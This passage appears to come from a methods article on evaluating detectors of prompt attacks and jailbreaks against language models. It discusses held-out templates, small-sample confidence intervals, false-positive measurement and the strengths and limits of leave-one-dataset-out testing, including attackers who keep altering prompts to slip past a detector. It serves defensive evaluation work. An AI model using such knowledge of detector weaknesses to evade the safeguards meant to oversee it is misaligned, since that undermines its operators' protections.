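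The option that takes the least compute is to withhold some templates and some content once, train one detector, and test it on separate sets. *The Model's Tell* uses this design for attacks on system prompts and for attacks that try to extract private documents from a language model's input, with separate test sets for new documents, new attack templates and both together. However, the scores depend more on which templates the researchers happened to withhold.

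#### Small datasets cannot support it

A team with only a few hundred attacks cannot set aside a large test set. Nested cross-validation lets it test on every prompt while keeping each test fold out of its tuning choices. The results will be uncertain, and a paper should report the confidence interval even if it is wide. Kapoor and Narayanan give an example from a civil war study whose test data included only 11 outbreaks of war. The model's AUROC was 0.85, but the 95% interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than the alternatives.

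For a small attack family, the paper can give a count, such as 14 of 19 caught, so that readers don't mistake the percentage for a precise estimate. Harmless prompts are usually easier to collect than attacks, so a shortage of attacks doesn't have to prevent a good estimate of the false-positive rate. If a team has too few harmless prompts to support a 1% false-positive rate, it should report results at 5% and make no claim about 1%.

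#### Real users' prompts are private

Academic researchers can use public collections of conversations. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds set on ToxicChat or WildChat carried over to the other collection better than thresholds set on Dolly, though not exactly. They warn that WildChat's labels come from automatic tools and that neither collection represents every product. A bank's customer service chatbot, for instance, would receive very different prompts.

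A company can measure false alarms on its own traffic and publish only the totals, not the prompts, as Anthropic did with its refusal rates. The useful figures are the number of prompts sampled, the number flagged, and how many in a human-reviewed sample of the flagged prompts were attacks. Readers still have to trust the company unless it lets an outside auditor repeat the measurement on its systems.

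#### LODO is too harsh or too lenient

LODO can be too strict because it may remove every example of a known kind of attack from the training data. A developer who expects password-extraction attacks would train on some, so a low score on a held-out set of them underestimates how well the finished detector would perform. An unusual or badly labelled dataset can also lower the average without revealing much about performance in real use.

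Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation can be too lenient when the remaining datasets closely resemble the one held out. Fomin warns that LODO understates the performance loss in real use when the datasets share a methodology. It also uses fixed prompts, so it does not measure how a detector would do against an attacker who keeps changing a prompt until it gets through. A small gap between cross-validation and LODO scores therefore does not guarantee safety.

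Both objections are good reasons not to use LODO as the only score. Operators who mainly face recycled jailbreaks can rely more on the grouped result, while those who expect unfamiliar attacks should give more weight to LODO and to tests in which people try to evade the detector. The paper should also list the LODO score for each dataset, because an average could hide a complete failure on the kind of attack an operator cares about most.
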